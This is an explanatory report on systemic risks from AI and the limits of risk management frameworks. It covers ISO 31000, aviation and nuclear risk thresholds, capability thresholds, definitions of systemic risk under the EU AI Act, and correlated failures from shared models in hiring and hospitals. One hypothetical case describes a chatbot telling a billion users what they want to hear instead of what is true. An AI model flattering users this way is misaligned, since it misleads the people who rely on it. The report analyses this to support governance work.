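# Systemic risks from AI and whether risk management frameworks can address them

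## What AI risk management frameworks are and what is asked of them

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation identifies, analyses, judges and reduces the risks of the AI it builds or uses. AI companies write such frameworks for their own models, while standards bodies and government agencies write general ones for others to adopt. Most frameworks focus on a single organisation, which makes them poorly suited to systemic risk, the risk of large harm that arises from or spreads through the links between many actors or systems. The EU AI Act gives the term "systemic risk" a different legal meaning.

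A hypothetical case from the labour market shows the difficulty. Five companies sell AI models that can do much of the work of a junior accountant or paralegal. Before each release, each company runs the tests in its framework, which cover risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and finds no reason to hold the model back. Several thousand employers then buy access. Each employer checks the tool for errors and leaks of client data, finds no problems, and decides to hire two trainees next year instead of six. No one has broken a rule or skipped a test, but two thirds of the entry-level posts at these employers are gone, and ten years later there are too few experienced accountants to check the models' work.

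The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists effects on the labour market among the systemic risks of AI. According to its table of company frameworks, those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft mainly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and the automation of AI research, and none of the three covers employment.

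The weight such a case deserves depends on how large the risks are. If they are large, somebody would have to address them, but people disagree about how much companies can do through their own risk management and how much should fall to regulators, who can bind all companies at once. There is also the practical question of what a revised framework could include that current ones lack.

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to programming. The most capable of these are called frontier AI. A developer builds a model, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation, as a bank does when it runs its customer service on a model bought from OpenAI. Some companies do both, including Google, Microsoft and, in a sense, any firm that retrains a purchased model on its own data. *Open Problems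 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations have no standard way to list which suppliers and components an AI product depends on, so it tends to be unclear who is responsible for what.

### The five stages of risk management

The usual template is *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, wrote these guidelines for organisations of every size and sector. They are only advice, and ISO states that a company cannot be certified for following them.

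Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a general-purpose model on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. It might go through the stages as follows (all numbers are invented).

During planning, the chain works out what the system is for, who will use it, how people might misuse it and which parts of the business the exercise covers. It also decides how much risk it will accept, before anyone has seen a test result. The chain expects a million questions a year, and its managers will accept at most one customer a year needing hospital treatment because of a wrong answer.

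Identification produces a risk register, a list of what could go wrong, with causes and consequences. The model might confuse two medicines with similar names, or give an adult dose for a child. It might also help someone trying to obtain a dangerous quantity of a medicine.

For the analysis, the chain's pharmacists put 10,000 typical questions to the model and find that five answers, or one in 2,000, give a dangerous dose. They estimate that one customer in fifty would follow such an answer without checking the packet and come to serious harm. Multiplying the two rates gives one case of serious harm per 100,000 questions, or about ten a year. Because this estimate is based on only five bad answers, the true figure could easily be half or double that.

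In the evaluation step, the chain compares the estimate with the limit. The estimate of ten exceeds the limit of one, so the chain cannot launch the system as it stands.

In the last stage, mitigation, the chain adds a filter that sends questions about doses to a human pharmacist. New tests show that the filter stops 19 of every 20 dangerous answers, which lowers the estimate to one case every two years. Risk managers call the original ten cases a year the inherent risk, and what remains after the safeguards the residual risk. The chain can now launch, but it has to keep monitoring and start the process again if the developer replaces the model. ISO calls the mitigation stage "risk treatment", a broader term that includes buying insurance. Ziosi and colleagues leave insurance out because it doesn't reduce the harm to customers.

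The whole calculation depends on the boundary that the chain drew around its own customers in the planning stage. If every other pharmacy in the country relies on the same model, all of them may give the same wrong answer about the same medicine in the same week, and the chain's register has no entry for that. ISO 31000 does not forbid such an entry, and ISO notes in its definition of a consequence that consequences can escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects". But ISO describes the subject of the guidelines as "risk faced by organizations", and a pharmacy chain that reads this in the ordinary way will not look beyond its own operations.

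### How other industries fix an acceptable level of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. The relevant definition here is the narrower one used in safety engineering, where risk is the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which makes a one per cent chance of 100 deaths equal to one certain death, since the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Regulators often do not want to treat these as equal. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits on fatalities usually set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, with lower frequencies for higher tolls.

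A limit of this kind is called a risk acceptance criterion. It is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which an organisation must act or stop. The best-known example is from civil aviation. US rules require that any failure condition that would normally destroy a large aircraft and kill many people on board be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) translates this into a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. The figure is one in ten million for failures that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

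The circular also gives the history of the one in a billion. In the 1960s British regulators who were certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. All such faults together should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total was hardly practical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

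(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The number therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Meeting it on paper is also not enough. The FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, and a favourable calculation does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that a failure can occur.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets two limits, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000,000, on the yearly risk that an individual will die from an accident on a nuclear site. These limits, from the 2020 revision of its principles, apply to the combined risk from all the facilities on the site. Koessler and colleagues mistakenly give the figures per plant-year, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat the error.

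Risk above the first limit is unacceptable, while risk below the second is broadly acceptable and inspectors do not press for improvements. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A draft revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, keeps both limits. It also sets separate limits for accidents that kill 100 people or more, which are ten times stricter, at one in 100,000 and one in ten million a year. The final text is due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

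In both industries, somebody first set a total risk and then divided it. The Concorde regulators divided the risk of an aircraft among its failure conditions, and British nuclear operators often divide the risk of a site among its facilities. A total is useful when many small risks may add up. AI had no such total in 2024, when Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept from their own models. A limit for the whole industry would be a further step.

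### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards and stand in for a direct measure of risk. These usually take the form of if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. The AI company Anthropic followed this pattern in the first version of its policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company tied levels of capability to required safeguards and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

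In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed one of these thresholds, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The main argument for measuring a model's capabilities rather than estimating its risk is that it is feasible. A developer can give a model a set of virology problems before release and score the answers. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to make a biological weapon, how competent they are, whether they will get access to the model and how well prepared the authorities are. Aviation regulators could start from an accident rate per million flight-hours, but new AI models have no such record. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that nobody can identify all the ways it could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a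 company that must stay below a numerical risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

They still consider risk the better measure in principle. A limit on risk refers to the harm people care about, and it can use the same unit for cyberattacks and weapons, so that a company does not accidentally hold one danger to a far stricter standard than another. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to look at the estimate and then decide it is acceptable. They advise combining risk limits with capability thresholds. A company should first decide how much risk it would accept, then model the main routes from a capability to harm, and use that model to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold the company mainly relies on in day-to-day decisions.

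Few developers had gone that far in 2024. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues made much the same complaint. But the Canadian developer Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, and some companies look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the models already available.

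A model's capability is a reasonable proxy for the risk that it will help someone build weapons, because expert knowledge is one of the things a would-be attacker lacks. It is a poor proxy for the harm to the trainee accountants. A test can show that a model does a trainee's work, but the harm depends on how many employers stop hiring trainees and what their competitors do next, neither of which is a property of the model. Ziosi and colleagues similarly conclude that risks to fundamental rights do not show up in a model's performance alone.

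### Three kinds of framework, and how they differ from laws

The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a general guide to finding, measuring and managing the effects of an AI system on individuals, communities and society. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it determines its role as, say, a producer or a customer. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it will handle severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Sixteen had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul the year before. Ziosi and colleagues think the existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, come from an earlier period and deal mainly with systems built for one purpose.

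A law binds the companies it covers without their consent, and an authority can enforce it, whereas a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a "voluntary framework". The company issued a substantially new version in February 2026, and by July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot count on a commitment from a year earlier still applying, although frequent revision is not a fault in itself when the technology changes this fast.

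Some voluntary practices are also becoming legal duties. GovAI credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The aviation and nuclear figures are not law, as the FAA and ONR state, but they help regulators judge for themselves whether a company has met its legal duties. For AI, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for checking a developer's decision about acceptable risk before a model is released.

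## What makes a risk from AI systemic

Economists applied the term "systemic risk" to banks long before anyone applied it to AI, and people in other fields have since broadened it in different ways. A chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent is a standard example of a systemic risk under some definitions but doesn't qualify under others.

### From banks to society at large

In 2003, the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott defined systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They based this definition on bank runs like those of the 1930s, when failures of local banks set off further failures across the whole financial system. In their view, the evidence for systemic risk is correlation among the parts, meaning that most or all of them get into trouble together. In 2008, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz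 instead described systemic risk as the probability that one event will start a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) presents these definitions alongside several from other fields.

Kaufman and Scott's definition is wider than Schwarcz's. If bank A cannot repay bank B, which then cannot repay bank C, the chain of defaults fits both definitions. But suppose the three banks have never lent to each other and all hold the same mortgage bonds, which lose half their value in a day. The banks fail together without passing losses to each other, which fits Kaufman and Scott's definition but not, strictly read, Schwarcz's. AI can cause both chains of failures and simultaneous failures from a shared source.

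EU law has had its own financial definition of systemic risk since 2010, written for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. It covers "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy, meaning the production and jobs outside finance. A risk must meet both conditions, which rules out an investment fund losing all its clients' money, because that does not disrupt the system, and a stock exchange closing for an afternoon, because that has little effect on jobs. The definition is fairly precise, but it leaves out any harm that does not pass through finance. The trainee accountants who never get hired would count only if, for example, so many people in their position defaulted on loans that banks got into difficulty.

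The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, extended the term "systemic risk" beyond finance in a 2003 report. The OECD counts a risk as systemic if it threatens a society's critical systems, such as health, transport, telecommunications and the environment, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal study of the EU AI Act. Technology adds to such risks partly by connecting people and organisations more closely. Carey gives the example of air travel, which brings help to disasters quickly but also carried COVID-19 around the world.

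The risk researcher Ortwin Renn and colleagues define systemic risks by four properties. They are complex, because they have many causes that are hard to separate or measure. They are uncertain, because nobody can predict well when the harm will occur or how bad it will be. They are ambiguous, because experts can interpret the same findings differently. Finally, their effects ripple into "other systems outside of the system of origin". These properties describe why a risk is hard to analyse more than how much damage it does. Most new technologies have the first three for a while, so a systemic risk differs from one that people do not yet understand almost entirely in its ripple effects.

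### Structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced a related idea, structural risk, to AI policy when most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Each category therefore suggests a remedy aimed at one agent, such as restraining the malicious user or making the engineer more careful. With a structural risk, changing any one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

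One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so a country that wanted to mobilise had to do it quickly and all at once. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped bring about a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

AI could change the situation of decision-makers in a similar way. If it helps states track submarines and missile launchers, a government may fear losing its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention that AI could displace workers by making it more and more attractive for firms to spend on machines instead of people.

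They also look at influence in the other direction, where existing pressures lead to what looks like a technical accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

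Engineers nearly always work under some pressure from the market or their managers, so if that pressure makes the Uber crash structural, almost all accidents are structural. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that a category for risks whose structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries, and that structural risk overlaps with misuse and accidents. One way to narrow the category is by whether anyone is to blame. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah takes "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That would exclude the Uber crash if one blames the engineers or their managers.

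However, blame is a poor guide to what would help. The employers who stop hiring trainees might be greedy or might be trying to avoid bankruptcy, but in both cases one employer changing course would save only a few jobs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original question, whether one agent could make much difference, is a better guide, although it leaves out the size of the problem. A ruinous price war between two bakeries is a structural problem but is too small to be a systemic risk.

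### Risks beyond a single model

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave systemic risks a chapter of their own, next to malicious use and malfunctions. It defined them as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models", and listed six:

- disruption of the labour market
- a widening gap between countries in AI research and development
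- market concentration and single points of failure
- damage to the environment
- violations of privacy
- infringement of copyright

A single point of failure is a part whose failure disrupts the whole system. The report's example is a bug in one AI system that organisations in finance or healthcare all rely on, which fits the older financial idea of systemic risk well. Other entries fit less well. For example, when a model leaks someone's medical details from its training data, the harm to that person comes from what that one model contains, regardless of how many other systems exist.

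*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering, objects that the contributors list risks without discussing whether the lists are complete or how they chose them. The 2026 edition gives this objection some support. Bengio and colleagues kept nearly the same definition of systemic risks, those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI. But the category now has only two entries, the labour market and a new one, human autonomy, which is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

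The stated reason is that the 2026 edition deals with "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves subjects such as privacy, copyright and the environment to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. A risk's absence therefore does not mean that the experts think it is small. The 2026 edition also drops the section on single points of failure, although it is hard to see why dependence on the most capable models would be less of an emerging risk than before.

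The new entry, human autonomy, also stretches the category, because a person can lose a skill without any connection to other people. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Such losses might add up across hospitals, courts and ministries until institutions can no longer oversee the AI they use, but Bengio and colleagues describe large accumulated effects of this kind as highly speculative.

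The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from AI45Lab, a Chinese research group, is also called SafeWork-F1. It starts from the same idea and adds a cause, tracing systemic risks to "mismatches between AI technology and existing social, economic, and institutional frameworks". The accountants' profession, for example, trains juniors by giving them simple work, and a model that does this work perfectly will still disrupt that arrangement. This definition usefully draws attention to the institution, which might find another way to train people. Its weakness is that, with hindsight, one can describe almost any harm from a new technology as a mismatch. AI45Lab also classifies failures that cascade from a single point in critical infrastructure as accidents, so its framework would probably put the dependence of many hospitals on one supplier in a different category from the loss of jobs.

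### The EU's legal definition

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act departs further from the financial meaning. Hacker and colleagues split its definition into three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

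None of these conditions requires the harm to come from interactions between several systems or firms, so the EU definition can cover one person who gets a model's help with a weapon. The harm to public safety is obvious, and the dangerous capability spreads with the model. The only real obstacle is that the risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because older models can also give an attacker some help.

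Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. On a strict reading, a whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, since older models pose all of these risks to some degree. On a broader reading, a risk qualifies if it comes from any ability that the most advanced models have, even one they share with older models, such as writing text. This would include large-scale discrimination and false answers. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the law to be this broad, but conclude that a middle reading prevails, which requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. The Act's preamble supports their conclusion by stating that systemic risks increase with the capabilities of models. Guidelines from the European Commission's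 AI Office also support it, since they exclude generic abilities.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the middle reading. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful chemical attack is one in 10,000 with last year's models and five in 10,000 with this year's. Under this reading, the increase makes the risk systemic in the EU legal sense. Suppose also that a model for screening job applications wrongly rejects 3% of applicants from an ethnic minority, the same share as its predecessor. That risk does not qualify, even if it affects millions of people.

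The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, explicitly includes weapons among the four systemic risks it specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The older idea of systemic risk still appears in the Act's preamble, where the last of many examples is an event that causes a chain reaction affecting "an entire city".

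Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the EU sense of systemic risk in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of the academic literature that shows how much this sense covers. They searched three databases for documents that mention AI together with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "structural risk", "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact". Three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents, discussed their disagreements and kept 86. The team used these to draw up 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

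Those search terms were very likely to turn up wars and rogue AI. The taxonomy is a useful summary of the large-scale harms that academics write about, but it can't show which of them depend on links between systems. It also doesn't show which are likely, because Uuk and colleagues deliberately recorded the claims without judging their plausibility. They describe the taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid reading, and some of the documents had not been peer reviewed. The categories are also different kinds of things. "Environment" is what is harmed, "irreversible change" is a property that many harms could have, and "governance" is largely about why the other risks are hard to control.

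Carey thinks the legal concept of systemic risk is itself the problem. In Carey's account, legislators added it to the Act late, after the release of ChatGPT, because they did not know what general-purpose models would do, and this scientific uncertainty became legal uncertainty. Companies now decide much of what the term means in practice when they assess their own models. Another problem is that the rules on systemic risk apply to models, while much of the harm occurs in the products built on them, which can escape close oversight unless they fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Carey still wants general-purpose AI to be regulated, but doubts that the concept of systemic risk is an adequate basis for doing so.

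Hacker and colleagues add that, under this definition, an older model may lose its classification when better models appear, because it is no longer among the most advanced, even though people use it as before and it is just as dangerous. Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people already do serious harm with image models that are far from the most advanced.

Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislator can have good reasons to put the heaviest duties on only a few models, such as sparing small companies, drawing a clear line or reserving enforcement for the most likely sources of harm. They object that the Act builds this choice into its definition of systemic risk. A legislator could fix this by defining systemic risk broadly and stating separately which models the duties cover.

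Carey's criticism is also weaker for risks that the Code names, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that signs the Code cannot decide to ignore these risks, and independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The criticism remains strong for other risks. The Code also requires companies to consider them, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues find it uncertain whether companies will do so in practice.

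### Four tests and five cases

Most of the disagreement between these definitions comes down to four questions:

1. Does the harm arise outside any single system? Kaufman and Scott's definition depends on this, as does the phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models".
2. Does the harm spread through links, from one firm, institution or person to the next? Schwarcz's chain and Renn's ripple effects both require it.
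3. Is the harm large for society? The financial definition in EU law and the AI Act both set a condition of this kind.
4. Does the risk lack a single owner, meaning one person or organisation that could remove most of it by acting differently? This is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question.

Suppose a man makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help and kills 200 people in a railway station. The harm is large, but it comes from one model and one user, and it does not spread. The developer is also responsible for preventing it, since it could have made the model refuse, at least if no rival model would have given the same help. A contagious virus would be different, because the harm would spread from person to person.

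In the second case, a fault at one AI supplier stops the software that thousands of hospitals use to sort emergency patients. The fault is in one system, but the harm is large because so many hospitals depend on it. Ambulances can drive to other hospitals if ten lose the software, but not if every hospital in the region does, so the harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected. The supplier is responsible for the fault and each hospital for its backup plan, but nobody is responsible for how many hospitals chose the same supplier.

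Job losses from millions of separate decisions pass the first test because every model may work exactly as intended. They pass the second to the extent that an employer who cuts costs with AI forces its competitors to do the same. Evidence is needed to establish whether the losses are large. No single employer or developer could prevent most of them.

The fourth case is a chatbot that tells a billion users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Even rare effects matter at that scale. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users may be unusually attached to it emotionally, and the same share of a billion would be 1.5 million people. But each conversation would do the same damage if the others had never taken place, so the total is a very large sum of individual harms. The developer could also retrain the model, although competition for users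 gives it a reason not to. The harm would become systemic if, for example, flattered voters or officials began to make worse decisions for everyone else. Hacker and colleagues take a broader view and recognise a "single-model" form of systemic risk, in which one widely used model repeats the same error in hiring, lending and other fields.

The last example is a crash in AI investments. Investors could decide that data centres will never earn back their cost, causing share prices to halve and lenders who financed the construction to cut back their loans to other businesses. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning, and no single investor could stop it. The size of the harm depends mostly on how much of the investment was financed with debt. If investors had used only their own money, they would still be poorer, but banks would have less reason to stop lending to other businesses.

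The table applies each definition to the five cases. Many of the entries are interpretations, because the sources of the definitions do not cover most of these cases.

| Definition | Help with a nerve agent | Hospital outage | Job losses | Flattering chatbot | Investment crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, in EU law | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the real economy suffers |
| OECD and Renn | No | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
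| Structural risk (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Yes | Doubtful | Arguable | Possibly, as manipulation | No |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | No, malicious use | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) | No, malicious use | Not listed | Yes | Yes, under autonomy | Not listed |
| SafeWork-F1 (AI45Lab) | No, misuse | No, accident | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

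The nerve agent counts as a systemic risk only under the AI Act. The outage may not qualify under the Act, because it would be just as bad if the hospitals relied on an older model. The investment crash is closest to what economists originally meant by systemic risk, but it does not appear by name in any of the AI lists.

This report keeps its initial definition of systemic risk as large harm that arises from or spreads through the links between many actors or systems. A risk must therefore pass the third test and at least one of the first two. A risk with a single owner can still be systemic. The lack of a single owner makes a risk harder to manage, but making it part of the definition would settle in advance whether one company's framework can deal with systemic risks.

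In this sense, the hospital outage is a systemic risk, and so are job losses and an investment crash if they are large enough. The nerve agent is not, and neither is the chatbot as long as its effects are limited to the individual user. An epidemic that began with a model's help would count because of how it spreads, although a developer can address the model's role in the same way as for the nerve agent. This report uses "in the EU legal sense" to refer to the AI Act's meaning.

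## Failures that many organisations share

The hospital outage in the previous section is an example of correlated failure, in which many organisations fail at once because they share a model, a supplier or a weakness. The risk is larger when their systems are less independent.

### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to sort emergency patients, and each faces a 1% chance per year that its system fails badly (the numbers are invented). If the hospitals use ten unrelated systems from ten suppliers, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If all ten hospitals use the same system, the chance is 1%.

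| In one year | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given hospital's system fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

Each hospital's risk register would list the same 1% chance of failure in both cases. Adding up all ten registers would also give 0.1 expected failures either way. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes the same problem at a hedge fund whose competitors train similar models on the same news feed. The fund's true risk depends on decisions at other firms, which its own risk process cannot detect.

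The difference matters because the harm from such outages can grow faster than the number of hospitals affected. Suppose harm rises with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so that one failure causes one unit of harm and ten cause 100. The shared system then causes 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of expected harm a year. The independent systems cause about 0.11 units, which is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean (0.099 + 0.01). The shared system is therefore about nine times as harmful. This understates the gap, because it treats independent failures in the same year as if they happened on the same day.

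Real systems usually lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the ten suppliers all trained their models on the same flawed medical records, creating a one in 1,000 chance per year that all ten systems fail together, while the rest of each hospital's 1% risk remains independent. The chance of a total failure would rise from 10^-20 to about 10^-3. Almost all of that chance comes from the small risk that the systems share, so a hospital can't work it out by counting suppliers.

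### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

A shared system can also do harm without breaking down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest person on its list who is still available. To rank candidates, a firm can rely on its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use the only vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it.

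In a simplified version with invented numbers, the pool contains one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. Recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, this person is ranked so low that nobody reaches them. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
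|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the outstanding candidate if it uses the algorithm, whether the other firm uses recruiters (56% against 42%) or the algorithm (40% against 36%). Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with a 40% chance each, when they could have had 42% each with their less accurate recruiters. Two independent teams of recruiters find the outstanding candidate 84% of the time between them, because one team often notices someone the other has missed, whereas a second firm using the same algorithm only reads further down the same list.

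Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general result of this kind under two conditions. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list, so a firm choosing second does better with an independent ranking than with its competitor's. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left. If both hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though this would leave them jointly worse off.

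The theorem does not show that every better algorithm has this effect. In the example, the loss occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below that range only one firm would want it, and above it both firms gain. The loss is also small, at two percentage points per firm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That is reassuring about the average quality of hires, but it does not address what happens when the shared algorithm breaks or keeps rejecting the same people.

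*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks at both employers and applicants in hiring simulations, using real CVs and job descriptions scored by 20 language models. In the first simulation, every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job.

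The second simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all used the same one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. When all employers used a single model, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because those the model rated highly received several offers and could choose between them.

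### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A hospital that worries about using the same model as its neighbours could buy from a different developer, but this helps only if the two models fail on different patients. Kim and colleagues tested how much models differ, using answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had guessed among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

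Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. A second good model therefore catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than one might hope. Shared mistakes don't necessarily become more frequent overall, because better models make fewer mistakes.

Some of this agreement is less worrying because it comes from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and flaws in the test caused some of the agreement on wrong answers. But a later experiment, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), suggests that such flaws explain only a small part. Small models made rough numerical estimates and tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction, with correlations of about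 0.4 to 0.7 after allowing for the size of the quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes:

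9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

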